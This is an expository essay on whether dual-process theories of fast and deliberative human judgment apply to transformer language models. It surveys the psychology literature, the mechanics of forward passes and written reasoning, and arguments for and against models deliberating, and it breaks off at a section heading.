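# Whether dual-process accounts of fast and deliberative judgment apply to transformer language models

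## Two kinds of thinking in people, and how a transformer produces an answer

Dual-process theories in psychology hold that people form judgments either quickly and without effort or slowly and by deliberate reasoning. A transformer language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece. Since about 2022, users and developers have had these models write out intermediate steps before answering, and many people now describe those steps as the model's slow thinking. Whether that description fits depends on what psychologists mean by the two kinds of thinking and on how a transformer produces an answer with and without those steps.

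### The human theory

Modern dual-process research begins with Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans, who published "Dual processes in reasoning?" in 1975. They used Wason's selection task, in which four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must pick only the cards needed to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The right choice is A and 7, because only a card that pairs an A with a number other than 3 can break the rule. About 10 percent of people choose correctly, according to *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013). Most pick A alone, or A and 3, the two cards the rule mentions. In a 1976 follow-up, Evans and Wason gave separate groups different solutions to a reasoning problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked for a justification. People confidently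 justified whichever solution they were given. Evans and Wason concluded that the stated reasons were rationalizations and that some other process had produced people's choices.

Other psychologists divided thinking differently. In 1996 Steven Sloman proposed that an associative system and a rule-based system run side by side and produce separate answers, so a person can be drawn to two contradictory beliefs at once. By 1999 Keith Stanovich had listed about a dozen such theories (23 by 2004). He named the two kinds of thinking they had in common System 1 and System 2, using neutral terms to avoid favouring any one theory. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick adopted the names in 2002. Kahneman's Nobel lecture that December, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, and his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) then brought the idea to a far wider public.

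The names "System 1" and "System 2" turned out to be misleading. *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (Evans, 2008) lists fourteen pairs of labels from the literature, such as automatic and controlled, experiential and rational, and impulsive and reflective, and warns readers not to infer from the list that people have just two systems. "System 1" is the more misleading name because it covers inborn modules, emotional reactions, habits, and skills that have become automatic with practice, and these need not share a mechanism. Stanovich came to prefer the plural term "the autonomous set of systems". He and Evans both returned to the older terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing, which distinguish two kinds of process without specifying how many systems carry them out.

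Evans and Stanovich also define the two types of thinking by only a few features. They treat the others as correlates, which tend to accompany one type under certain conditions but need not. The popular version of the theory groups a dozen contrasts together as if each implied the rest.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | Autonomous; does not require working memory | Requires working memory; cognitive decoupling and mental simulation |
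| Correlates | Fast | Slow |
| | Parallel, high capacity | Serial, limited capacity |
| | Nonconscious | Conscious |
| | Associative | Rule-based |
| | Biased responses | Normatively correct responses |
| | Independent of cognitive ability | Correlated with cognitive ability |

A process is autonomous if it runs whenever its trigger appears, without direction from higher-level control. Working memory is the small store where a person holds and manipulates information for a few seconds. Its capacity differs reliably between people, and those differences correlate with general intelligence. Cognitive decoupling means keeping a supposition separate from one's beliefs, so that one can reason from "suppose the ball cost 10 cents" without believing it.

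Speed and error are only correlates of Type 1 processing. A fast response doesn't prove that Type 1 processing produced it, since a person can also apply an explicit rule quickly and casually. Intuitive answers can also be right, and reflective ones wrong. A chess master's first impression of a position is usually good because long practice has attached it to useful cues. Evans and Stanovich call an environment benign if it has such cues and nobody is exploiting them, and hostile if the cues are missing or someone, such as an advertiser, has arranged them for his own advantage. The close link between Type 1 processing and error appears in hostile environments, and laboratory puzzles are usually designed to be hostile.

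Some of the evidence for a difference in kind comes from studies of belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. When an argument was invalid, 71 percent accepted it if the conclusion was believable ("some addictive things are not cigarettes"), and 10 percent did if it was unbelievable ("some millionaires are not rich people"). For valid arguments the figures were 89 and 56 percent, so both logic and belief influenced the answers. In later experiments, when people reasoned under time pressure or while holding something else in memory, logical accuracy fell and belief bias rose. If the extra burden had only made the task harder, people would probably have guessed, which would have weakened both influences. Instead, the burden seems to have impaired one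 process but not the other. Evans and Stanovich also cite supporting brain-imaging results, in which reason-based answers go with activity in right prefrontal regions that psychologists associate with executive control.

Sloman has the two types of processing run side by side, whereas Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman hold a default-interventionist view, in which Type 1 processing supplies an answer first and Type 2 processing may or may not replace it. Whether it does depends partly on what Valerie Thompson calls the feeling of rightness, the confidence that comes with a first answer. People who have more of it spend less time rethinking and change their answers less often, even on tasks where their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. Disposition also matters, since some people are more inclined to check. Because a person can have ample capacity to override a first answer but little inclination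 to do so, Stanovich splits Type 2 processing into two levels. The algorithmic level suppresses the first answer and simulates alternatives, while the reflective level holds the person's goals and standards and starts the override.

The theory has serious critics, some of whom argue that a single process would explain the same data. *Emotion Beyond Bias* accepts the reforms as real advances but finds that the distinction explains less as a result. The reformed version is still the right one to test on language models, because the popular version is too vague to be proven wrong.

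### The bat and the ball

One small puzzle has come to stand for the whole theory. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball together, and the bat's price is $1.00 higher than the ball's. How much does the ball cost? Write x for the price of the ball in dollars. The bat then costs x + 1.00, and

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10
2x = 0.10
x = 0.05

If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents. Most people first think of 10 cents, which is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Kahneman and Frederick, in a passage that Drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018) quotes, attribute the error to how naturally $1.10 splits into $1 and 10 cents. In a lecture that the Harvard Gazette reported in *Nobel Prize winner discusses judgment and intuition* (2008), Kahneman said that System 1 comes up with an answer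 "and it's immediate, and it's wrong". The tempting wrong answer to a problem like this is called the lure.

The claim that 10 cents comes to mind first is a claim about a process nobody can see, and Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gives four reasons to believe it:

- Of all the wrong answers people could give, the lure dominates. Nearly everyone who does not answer 10 cents answers 5.
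- People who get it right often thought of the lure on the way. On paper forms Frederick found 10 cents crossed out beside 5 cents, and never the reverse.
- Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent. Presumably the second group had noticed the trap.
- People do much better on a version that invites calculation: a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel.

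The banana item uses the same algebra as the bat-and-ball problem, but its total doesn't split into two round sums. With x for the price of the bagel, 2x = 37 − 13 = 24, so the bagel costs 12 cents. If the difficulty of the bat-and-ball problem lay in the algebra, the two items should be about equally hard.

Frederick added two problems to the bat-and-ball problem to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is 5 minutes, since each machine makes one widget in that time, and the tempting wrong answer is 100. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size daily and covers a lake in 48 days, when did it cover half the lake? The answer is day 47, and the tempting wrong answer is 24. Frederick designed the test to measure the ability or disposition to "resist reporting the first response that comes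 to mind".

An ordinary hard calculation, such as Frederick's example of the square root of 19,163, would not work for this. No number springs to mind, so there is no first impression to resist, and a wrong answer shows only that the calculation went wrong somewhere. Errors are informative when a problem has a tempting wrong answer, because someone who writes "10 cents" has very probably reported a first impression, whereas someone who writes "7 cents" has made some other mistake.

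Among 3,428 respondents in 35 studies, most of them American undergraduates, the mean score was 1.24 out of 3. A third scored zero and 17 percent scored 3. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where scores were highest, only 48 percent scored 3.

The test measures some skill with numbers as well as reflection. Later work has also found that some people start with the correct answer, while others reflect at length and still get it wrong. Estimates from 2016 suggest that between 44 and 51 percent of research participants had seen the test before. Prior exposure is also a concern with language models, because researchers have given them the test many times and their training text contains a great deal of discussion of it.

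### What a transformer does

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM" for any large transformer-based model that processes language, code, images or similar data. Here we need only consider text. Suppose the input is the bat-and-ball problem followed by the words "The ball costs".

A program called a tokenizer first cuts this text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries or more. The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. It also uses information about the order of the tokens.

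The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, gives each position a blend of information from that position and the ones before it, in proportions the network computes from the vectors. This is how the vector for "ball" near the end of the text can pick up information about prices from the beginning. The second part, a feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received, so a position's vector accumulates information as it passes through the layers.

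After the last layer the network converts the vector at the final position into a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

Here i is one token, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. A low T concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high T spreads it out. Computing these probabilities from the input tokens is called a forward pass. The standard design has a fixed number of layers, so each new token takes the same number of successive steps, whether the question is what two and two make or what the ball costs.

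A forward pass produces only probabilities for the next token. Ordinary code outside the network then chooses a token, either at random according to those probabilities or by taking the most likely one. This step is called sampling. The code adds the chosen token to the end of the input and runs another forward pass. The loop continues until the model produces a special end-of-text token or the code reaches a length limit.

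Most systems store the intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuse them to avoid repeating the computation. The stored values add no information, because anyone with the weights and the text so far could recompute them. The weights are the numbers that training has set, billions of them in a large model, and they do not change while the model answers.

### Written reasoning, reasoning models and effort settings

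A direct answer comes straight after the question. To be correct, the model must give the token for 5 more probability than the token for 10 in the single forward pass after "The ball costs", and it must do any algebra within that pass.

With written reasoning, also called chain of thought, the model first produces other tokens: let the ball cost x, then the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10. Each of these goes back into the input. When the model finally has to produce a price, the line "2x = 0.10" is already there in the text, and the remaining task is to halve ten cents. (The steps are an illustration of the mechanism. That the model really relies on them is a separate claim.)

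In symbols, let q be the question, r the written reasoning, a the answer and θ the weights. The probability of a given answer is

direct: p_θ(a | q)
reasoned: Σᵣ p_θ(r | q) · p_θ(a | q, r)

The sum is over all the reasoning the model might write, and each run samples one instance. Every term uses the same θ, so the reasoned answer comes from the same network and the same layers as the direct answer. The reasoned answer takes more forward passes, perhaps two hundred instead of one, and the later passes have a longer text as input. The question may also include an instruction or a marker that makes written reasoning more or less likely, but that is also a difference in the input.

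Early on, users got models to write out their reasoning by including a phrase such as "think step by step" or a few worked examples in the input. A reasoning model does this without being asked because it has been trained to, usually by reinforcement learning. Typically, the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the kinds of text that led to correct answers more probable. The reasoning model therefore has different weights from the model its developers started with, but after training, one set of weights produces both its reasoning and its answers. In models that allow reasoning to be turned off, the same weights also produce the direct answers.

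Many reasoning models come with an effort setting, which lets a user or developer choose how much written reasoning to have, on a scale such as low to high or as a maximum number of tokens. Developers do not always publish how theirs works. It can be an instruction in the input that training has tied to longer or shorter reasoning, or a cap that outside software enforces, and in either case the setting leaves the weights alone. (Some products instead send easy questions to a smaller model and hard ones to a larger. The weights then do differ, but the choice happens outside both models.)

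### What a model would need

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook for engineers, calls large language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they generate text token by token and can reason in steps. It reserves "System 1" for models that reach a decision in one or a few forward passes. This distinction is useful for choosing software, but as psychology it relies on slowness and seriality, which Evans and Stanovich treat as correlates of deliberative thinking, not defining features. Any long output has both, even a recitation of the alphabet, so these features are not enough to settle the comparison.

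The exact question is which features a model would need for the human contrast to apply to it. Four matter:

1. Separate machinery. Evans and Stanovich hold that two types of process, properly so called, imply distinct cognitive and neural systems. Identical weights rule out two networks, but they do not rule out two mechanisms within one network, such as groups of components that are active during written reasoning and idle during a direct answer.

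2. Dependence on working memory. This is the defining feature of Type 2 processing, so a model without any counterpart to it would fall outside the definition however well it reasoned. The obvious candidate is the text the model has written so far. It would have to do the job that working memory does in people, which means that interference with it should damage reasoned answers and leave direct ones mostly intact, much as a memory load damages logic and spares belief.

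3. A switch, meaning whatever mechanism decides that intuition is not enough and starts deliberation. In people it responds to the feeling of rightness and to a person's standards. A user who turns up an effort setting has made that decision on the model's behalf, so the case for a switch needs something inside the model that varies with the difficulty of the question or the reliability of a first answer, and that lengthens the reasoning accordingly.

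4. A characteristic pattern of errors. Direct answers should go wrong towards the lure rather than at random, written reasoning should correct them, and the trouble should mostly disappear on items like the banana and the bagel, where the algebra stays and the lure goes. Errors are only a correlate of the two types in people, so a model could show this whole pattern and still lack the other three features. They are also by far the easiest of the four to measure.

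## The case that written reasoning is a model's slow thinking

People who believe that written reasoning is a model's slow thinking make one of two claims. The strong claim is that a forward pass is System 1 and written reasoning is System 2, so a reasoning model has both. The modest claim is that human slow thinking is itself repeated fast thinking, with words or images carrying results from one step to the next, and that a model which keeps rereading its own text may be doing something similar. Computer scientists mostly make the strong claim, while the modest claim comes largely from philosophy. The modest claim is easier to defend against the obvious objection that a model's reasoning is only more output from the same weights.

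### How the mapping arose

AI researchers adopted the distinction between the two systems before language models could usefully reason in writing. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, conjectured in 2017 that a network would have to condense raw data into a stream of a few sparsely related concepts. He later called for deep learning to gain "System 2" abilities, which neural networks then lacked.

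In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) looked for slow thinking outside neural networks. They drew "a very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and symbolic AI, the older tradition of programs that apply logic, search and planning to explicit knowledge. Their paper sets out a research agenda and describes no working system. They wanted a machine that could determine when to use its slow component, for instance when the fast one found no answer, a mistake would be serious, or somebody would need an explanation. They asked whether a machine's System 2 would have to work one step at a time, as a person's does. They also acknowledged that the parallel is imperfect, since human System 1 includes common sense and a basic grasp of causes, which machine learning seemed to lack.

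*Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey of systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs, uses the same mapping. *ThinkSum* (2022) applies a version of it to language models, in which the model supplies quick associations and a "controller" outside the model combines them by probabilistic inference. In all these proposals System 2 is a separate component, so they would easily meet the requirement that the two types of process run on different systems.

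Around 2022, according to van Duijn and colleagues, language models did badly on school word problems, and making the models bigger had not fixed this. GPT-3 got about 15 percent right on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 such problems written by people. Van Duijn and colleagues write that a model that has to answer at once "provides an answer quickly—any answer", whereas a person divides the problem into steps. Getting the model to write the steps first greatly improved its results, and researchers could now find something that looked like System 2 in the model's written reasoning, without a second program. *Decoding Stumpers* (2023) reported that several papers had already credited language models with System 2 capabilities.

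Later papers applied the labels to other things. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) applies them to tasks, and classes translation and question answering as System 1 tasks, which models already do well. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) applies them to generations of models. It describes ordinary language models as making fast decisions but lacking depth, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as "closely mimicking the deliberate reasoning of System 2". *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) applies them to effort settings, with System 1 at "none" and System 2 at "high", and adds that, unlike people, models do not switch between the two on their own.

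So within about six years "System 2" went from meaning a kind of program to meaning a position on an adjustable scale. Some authors use several meanings at once. Van Duijn and colleagues assign step-by-step reasoning to System 2 and, a paragraph later, add the external tools a model calls, because those tools come from the symbolic tradition. Roitman assigns whole language models to System 2. An adjustable scale also fits awkwardly with Evans and Stanovich's distinction between two kinds of process, which has no intermediate positions.

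The usual argument for the current mapping is based on errors. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) links direct answers to System 1 because they show its typical mistakes, and extended reasoning to System 2 because it largely avoids them. A pocket calculator avoids those mistakes too, so a better argument for the strong claim would use the features that define the two systems, which are autonomy for System 1 and dependence on working memory for System 2.

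### The context window as a notepad

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) comes closest to arguing that written reasoning is a model's slow thinking. The paper describes language models as "System 1 thinkers" on the surface, because each forward pass runs automatically and in one direction. The network has no short-term memory in which to hold an assumption, go back to it and try another.

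They draw an inference from this that psychologists cannot draw about people. Someone who answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem may have reasoned carefully and made a mistake. If a model gives the tempting answer without any written reasoning, Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that it can only have come from a process like System 1, because the model had nothing else to use. (This assumes that one pass through dozens of layers has no room for several steps of reasoning, which nobody can simply read off the architecture.)

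They argue that the missing memory comes from outside the network. The text that the model rereads before each new word, called the context, can serve as an "external short-term memory" where it keeps partial solutions, checks its starting assumptions and tests alternatives. They compare this to a person working out a sum on a notepad. They say the model does not produce any single word deliberately, but the words together come to resemble a System 2 process. After experiments in which switching written reasoning on and off changed the model's errors, they suggest that written reasoning also serves as a System 2 process. They add that they do not mean to equate artificial intelligence with human cognition.

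Their account fits the mechanism, since a model's written intermediate results have to go in the context. But the argument holds only if the context is a short-term memory rather than a notepad.

People use notepads to relieve working memory. Someone multiplying on paper doesn't have to remember the partial products, but she still has to hold the current step in mind, remember where she is and decide what to write next. Psychologists would count her work as Type 2 processing because of what she still does in her head. If a model's context is only a notepad, the model has an aid to deliberation but may lack deliberation itself. If the context is the model's working memory, the model meets the definition of Type 2 processing, but then we should expect the context to function as working memory does.

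A model's context does part of the job of working memory. A model can write "2x = 0.10" and then halve it, and its context holds thousands of tokens at least, compared with the few items in human working memory. Keeping track of things that change is harder. Van Duijn and colleagues, drawing on studies from 2024 and 2025, report that when a model plays the opening moves of a board game against itself, pieces may vanish or appear between moves. The text contains every move, but the model has to work out the current position from them, and it makes mistakes in doing so. Telling it to write down all the values before each step can help, though they call this fix cumbersome and error-prone. These failures show that having the information in the text is not enough to keep track of it reliably, but they do not show that the context cannot be a working memory, since people who play chess without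 seeing the board make similar mistakes.

### Slow thinking as a virtual system

One objection to everything so far is that written reasoning comes from the same weights as a direct answer. If one forward pass is an intuition, then two hundred forward passes are two hundred intuitions, and the model never deliberates. Someone who holds the modest claim can accept this description and reply that people also deliberate through a series of intuitions.

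The philosopher Keith Frankish has worked out this reply most fully, though he devised it for people rather than language models. Dual-process theorists have left open whether the two types of processing use separate neural resources or the same ones. He argues that intuitive processes carry out most of the processing in both. In his account, deliberating is something a person does by consciously manipulating symbols she has learned from her culture, such as words, numerals and diagrams, sometimes on paper but more often in imagination. She does this to break a hard problem into pieces small enough for intuition to handle, which Frankish calls "deliberative mastication".

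His example is long division. Take 12,345 ÷ 42:

- How many 42s are there in 123? Two, which leaves 39.
- Bring down the 4. How many 42s are there in 394? Nine, which leaves 16.
- Bring down the 5. How many 42s are there in 165? Three, which leaves 39.

The answer is 293, remainder 39. Hardly anyone could see that at a glance, but a practised person can answer each of the three questions with a quick estimate and a simple subtraction. Intuitive processes start the procedure, read each line, supply each digit and recognize when there is nothing left to bring down. Frankish thinks most deliberation is the same sort of activity, with inner speech or mental pictures in place of pencil and paper. On this view, System 2 is a virtual system with no machinery of its own. It exists only as a pattern of activity that the intuitive processes produce, much as a simulated computer exists only as a program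 running on a real one.

The account explains why deliberation demands so much attention and working memory, which people need to form and hold images. It also explains why people can report how they deliberated, since they can recall the images and words. Theorists no longer have to find a second reasoning system in the brain, although Frankish accepts that deliberation also draws on working memory, language and perception.

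Peter Carruthers, another philosopher, defends a related view in which deliberation runs in cycles. A person mentally rehearses an action, very often an act of speech. The resulting inner speech becomes available to many intuitive systems at once, much as someone else's speech would. These systems respond with inferences, memories and feelings, which prompt the next rehearsal.

*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an essay by Kaj Sotala, reaches a similar conclusion from Evans and Stanovich's definition of Type 2 processing. Kahneman's standard example of a System 2 task is 17 × 24. One way to solve it starts with 10 × 24 = 240, which most adults produce almost automatically. They then hold 240 in working memory, work out 7 × 24 = 168, and add the two to get 408. Each step is a Type 1 operation, or soon breaks down into several, and working memory carries the results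 between them. Sotala analyzes ten of Kahneman's other examples the same way. To count the letter *a* on a page, for instance, a person spots each *a* automatically and adds one to a running total. The essay also quotes Evans, who in 2012 described Type 2 systems as "ad hoc committees" that form for one problem and then disband, and said that some rapid, preconscious process must assemble them.

These arguments rely on examples and simplicity, not on an experiment that could distinguish a virtual system from a real one. Sotala's evidence that 10 × 24 is a Type 1 operation is mainly that it feels like one. Still, Sotala takes the definition that psychologists prefer and asks what has to happen in a person's head for it to apply, which is a better starting point than the popular picture of two characters, one hasty and one wise.

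### What follows for a language model

The modest claim, set out as an argument, runs like this:

1. Human deliberation consists of intuitive steps, linked by symbols that a person produces and then takes in again.
2. It is real deliberation all the same.
3. Written reasoning consists of forward passes, linked by tokens that a model produces and then takes in again.
4. Written reasoning lacks nothing else that human deliberation needs.
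5. Therefore written reasoning is real deliberation.

If the two premises about people are true, a process can consist entirely of repeated intuition and still be deliberation. In that case, the comparison is not refuted by the objection that written reasoning is "only more tokens from the same weights", which would otherwise look decisive.

Showing that the weights are no obstacle to deliberation does not show that the model deliberates. Someone humming a tune also produces each note, hears it and goes on to the next, and nobody would call that deliberation. The argument needs the further premise that the model lacks nothing else that deliberation requires.

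A critic can also reject the first premise, that human deliberation is only intuition linked by symbols. Evans and Stanovich cite brain-imaging evidence that ties reasoned answers to regions with a special role in executive control. Sotala concedes that some components specifically serve Type 2 processing, such as working memory stores and rules for transforming their contents, though these can do nothing without Type 1 processes to supply them. If people have machinery reserved for deliberation, it matters again whether a transformer does. Attention is not reserved for reasoning in the way Sotala's components are, because it runs on every forward pass, including the one that produces a direct answer.

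Imagery is the weakest candidate for what else a model's written reasoning might be missing. People do reason with pictures and imagined movements, but someone who works through a tax form entirely in inner speech is still deliberating. Another candidate is bodily feedback. When a person imagines telling a friend bad news, the scene may make her wince, and on Carruthers's account that reaction is part of how she judges the plan. A text-only model gets back only the words, which could matter a lot when deciding how to treat someone and very little in long division.

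People have to break problems up partly because their working memory is limited, which also helps explain why deliberation is tiring. A model breaks problems up because each forward pass has a fixed number of layers. But Evans and Stanovich list limited capacity only as a correlate of Type 2 processing, and a person with an enormous working memory could presumably still deliberate.

Control is the most serious of these. In Frankish's account, intuitive processes check at every stage whether the chain is making progress and should continue, which distinguishes working on a problem from merely having one thought after another. A model has the means to do something similar, since every forward pass can raise or lower the probability that the reasoning ends. There is also suggestive evidence from training. Van Duijn and colleagues report that during reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's R1-Zero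 began spending longer on problems by re-evaluating its first approach, though nobody had programmed it to. Rereading a first approach and improving it is how control should look from the outside. But the same text could come from a model that has learned how people write when they reconsider, so such examples cannot settle the matter alone.

Frankish's view of deliberation also supports the modest claim. On this view, people deliberate with symbols and procedures that they learn from others, such as long division. Language models, too, learn their ways of reasoning from human writing. If deliberation is a cultural practice that intuitive processes can learn to carry out, it is less surprising that a network trained on the written record of that practice would learn some of it.

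### People modelled as language models

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, explain how people follow social norms by treating a person as having something like a language model in the brain. Given a situation, this network completes the pattern with what a person like this would do next. In their account, a fast judgment is an immediate response or a short chain of thought, and a slow judgment is a long chain from the same weights. In 2007, before large language models existed, the psychologists Cunningham and Zelazo suggested something similar, that implicit and explicit social judgments come from one network and differ in how much time and reflection they get.

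In the bat-and-ball problem, the question makes two continuations likely, "10 cents" and the start of an equation. The more evenly probability spreads over the possible next steps, the higher the entropy:

H = −Σᵢ p(i) log₂ p(i)

If two continuations each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, but if their probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, it is about 0.29 bits. Leibo and colleagues propose that people experience high entropy as a sense of conflict, which would explain why many who answer 10 cents still seem to notice that something is off. On this view, deliberation is a learned habit for getting out of that state rather than the work of a second system.

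They also explain why a memory load damages reasoning more than intuition. In the theory, each person has a global workspace, a shared state through which parts of the brain exchange their contents. A long chain of thought has to pass through the workspace one step at a time, and someone who is rehearsing digits keeps putting the digits there instead. A short response can finish before the digits interrupt it. Evans and Stanovich treat the effects of load as evidence for two types of process, so it would be significant if one network could produce them.

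The theory can explain why thinking harder sometimes makes people more biased, which is difficult to explain on the popular view. In experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues, people read a table of figures that seemed at first to support one conclusion but supported the opposite once they compared the ratios. Some versions concerned a skin cream and others a ban on guns. Leibo and colleagues write out the possible reasoning of a committed supporter of gun control, who compares the ratios, dislikes the result, decides that he must have misread the figures and returns to his first conclusion. People who are better with numbers may find it easier to produce such excuses. In this theory, mental effort is just the length of a chain of reasoning, and length alone does not make the chain more likely to reach the truth.

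With practice, a skill that once took a long chain of reasoning can become a habit, even a step of formal logic. In a model, this means the skill is stored in the weights. ThinkSum draws a similar parallel, observing that large models can directly answer problems that smaller ones could solve only by iterating. However, a person can get faster during an afternoon of practice and keep the skill, whereas a model's weights don't change until its developers train it again.

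Leibo and colleagues give a worked-out account of how a single network could produce findings that psychologists have explained with two systems. Citing their theory as evidence that language models deliberate would be circular, because they assume at the outset that people resemble language models. Their explanation of memory load also requires adding a workspace whose contents get displaced, and a transformer's context does not lose its contents in this way. Inserting digits between the steps of a model's reasoning may well distract it, but the earlier steps remain in the text and the model can still attend to them.

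### Sun's case for an explicit partner

Sun (2024), in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, agrees with half of the mapping. He argues that language models correspond well to human intuition and instinct, but he thinks they do not supply System 2. Models and human intuition are both associative, pick up statistical patterns from long experience, judge by similarity and often fail to follow rules strictly. He adds that models also behave like people, reasoning more accurately when the logically correct conclusion is also believable. In a test of predicting what someone with a false belief would do, a model was right 74.5 percent of the time and people 82.7 percent.

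Sun distinguishes explicit from implicit processes by how they work rather than by their speed. Explicit processes use symbols and apply rules exactly, while implicit ones use distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern across many units, and give approximate results. By that standard, making a model's output longer does not turn an implicit process into an explicit one. Sun cites studies in which models chose the answer that shared the most words with the question, or the plausible answer over the logical one. He admits that people do this too, but says educated people can stop, for example when they prove a theorem.

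So he proposes combining language models with Clarion, the cognitive architecture he has developed over several decades. Clarion has separate subsystems for action, reasoning, motivation and self-monitoring. Each has a lower level, which is a neural network, and an upper level, which holds symbols and rules. In the new version, Clarion_L, a language model at the lower level of the reasoning subsystem supplies intuition, and another at the lower level of the action subsystem supplies instinct. Clarion can extract explicit rules from what the lower level has learned, and the lower level learns rules that the upper level applies often enough. This design is much closer to what Booch and colleagues had in mind than to a reasoning model.

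Sun concedes that bigger models might one day handle symbols fully. He recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted that computers would never beat the best chess players because they lacked intuition, and that Deep Blue then won by brute force. But even if a language model could do this, Sun would keep the explicit processes separate. He says that people want systems they can inspect and control, and that a complete mind needs to monitor itself, change its reasoning without retraining and learn properly from a single example.

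Wanting systems we can inspect is a good reason to build Clarion_L, but it doesn't show that a language model cannot deliberate. Self-monitoring and flexible reasoning are more relevant, but Sun asserts more than he demonstrates about what models cannot do there. Most of the studies he relies on date from 2021 to 2024 and tested models that had no training in long written reasoning. *From System 1 to System 2*, published months after his paper, reports that reasoning models perform at an expert level in mathematics and coding. That weakens his claim about what language models can do but not his definition, because a system might get the right answers to hard problems by approximate means.

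Sun's best support may be what van Duijn and colleagues call the "knowing-doing gap". A model can often write a correct program to solve a problem, but it makes mistakes with the values when asked to carry out that program itself, step by step. Some commercial chatbots get around this by handing the program to an ordinary interpreter, which runs it exactly. The interpreter is a plain example of the explicit partner Sun wants. But van Duijn and colleagues point out that people have the same gap. We can explain long division and still get 12,345 ÷ 42 wrong, and most of us use a calculator when the answer matters.

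## The case that a transformer has no deliberative faculty

Sun would place an explicit reasoner alongside the language model because he doubts that the model can reason explicitly on its own. Some computer scientists and philosophers go further, arguing that a transformer cannot have a deliberative faculty at all because it produces all its text by repeating one operation. They mostly accept that written reasoning improves a model's answers, but they deny that the improvement comes from reflection.

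### The same-weights argument

Suppose a model working on the bat-and-ball problem writes "The ball costs 10 cents. Wait, that can't be right", and then reaches 5 cents. A defender of the argument would say that the same weights produced "10 cents" and "Wait" in the same way, even though the text reads like a first impression followed by a second thought. Nothing in the architecture separates reflex from reflection. The training text is full of people who stop and reconsider, so a network that has learned its patterns will write "Wait" where such a person would have. On this view, the correction is another sample from the same source as the first answer, and no part of the model is built to override the rest.

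*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) shows that a transformer processes its own output exactly as it processes a user's text. If a model always picks the most probable next token, and picks "sat" after "The cat", the rest of its output will be the same as if the user had typed "The cat sat". So if someone inserts "Wait, that can't be right" into a model's reasoning by hand, the next forward pass is the same as if the model had produced those words itself, whereas for a person, reading someone else's doubt is different from having one.

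*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to someone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds her memory resets to what it was when she came in, and between resets she can read the board and add one word. The model produces its reasoning and its answer in the same way, so the paper distinguishes them by their function. The answer has to make sense to a reader, whereas the reasoning only has to help produce the answer. A phrase in the reasoning such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might therefore be a code for something else. The paper gives the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) but adds 10 to each one it writes down and subtracts 10 when it reads them back. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which the program can use correctly but which would mislead a reader.

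The argument combines three claims: the model has no separate module for deliberation, its reflective and unreflective tokens come from the same kind of process, and later tokens have no authority over earlier ones. Only the first follows from the architecture, and it needs qualifying.

### No separate module

A standard transformer has no component designed for deliberation, as anyone can confirm from the published design of an open model. Training may still have given some components a special role in written reasoning, but finding out requires examining the trained network.

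In some models, it is only roughly true that every token passes through the same weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek's R1, a layer contains many alternative feed-forward networks, and a small learned router sends each token through a few of them. "Wait" and "10 cents" may therefore pass through partly different weights. Nobody designed the router to separate deliberative from fast judgment, though training might lead it to do something similar.

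How much a missing module matters depends on what deliberation requires. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) say a system mimics a capacity when it reproduces the outward signs without the mechanism the capacity is ordinarily thought to need. They don't mean this as an insult, and they allow that a mimic could be more useful than the real thing. Their own blueprint for human-like intelligence includes a salience mechanism, which selects a small part of a constantly active web of associations for deliberate processing. If deliberation needs a mechanism like that, a model without one can only mimic it. But the absence of a separate module matters much less if Frankish is right that human slow thinking has no machinery of its own.

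### No difference in kind of process

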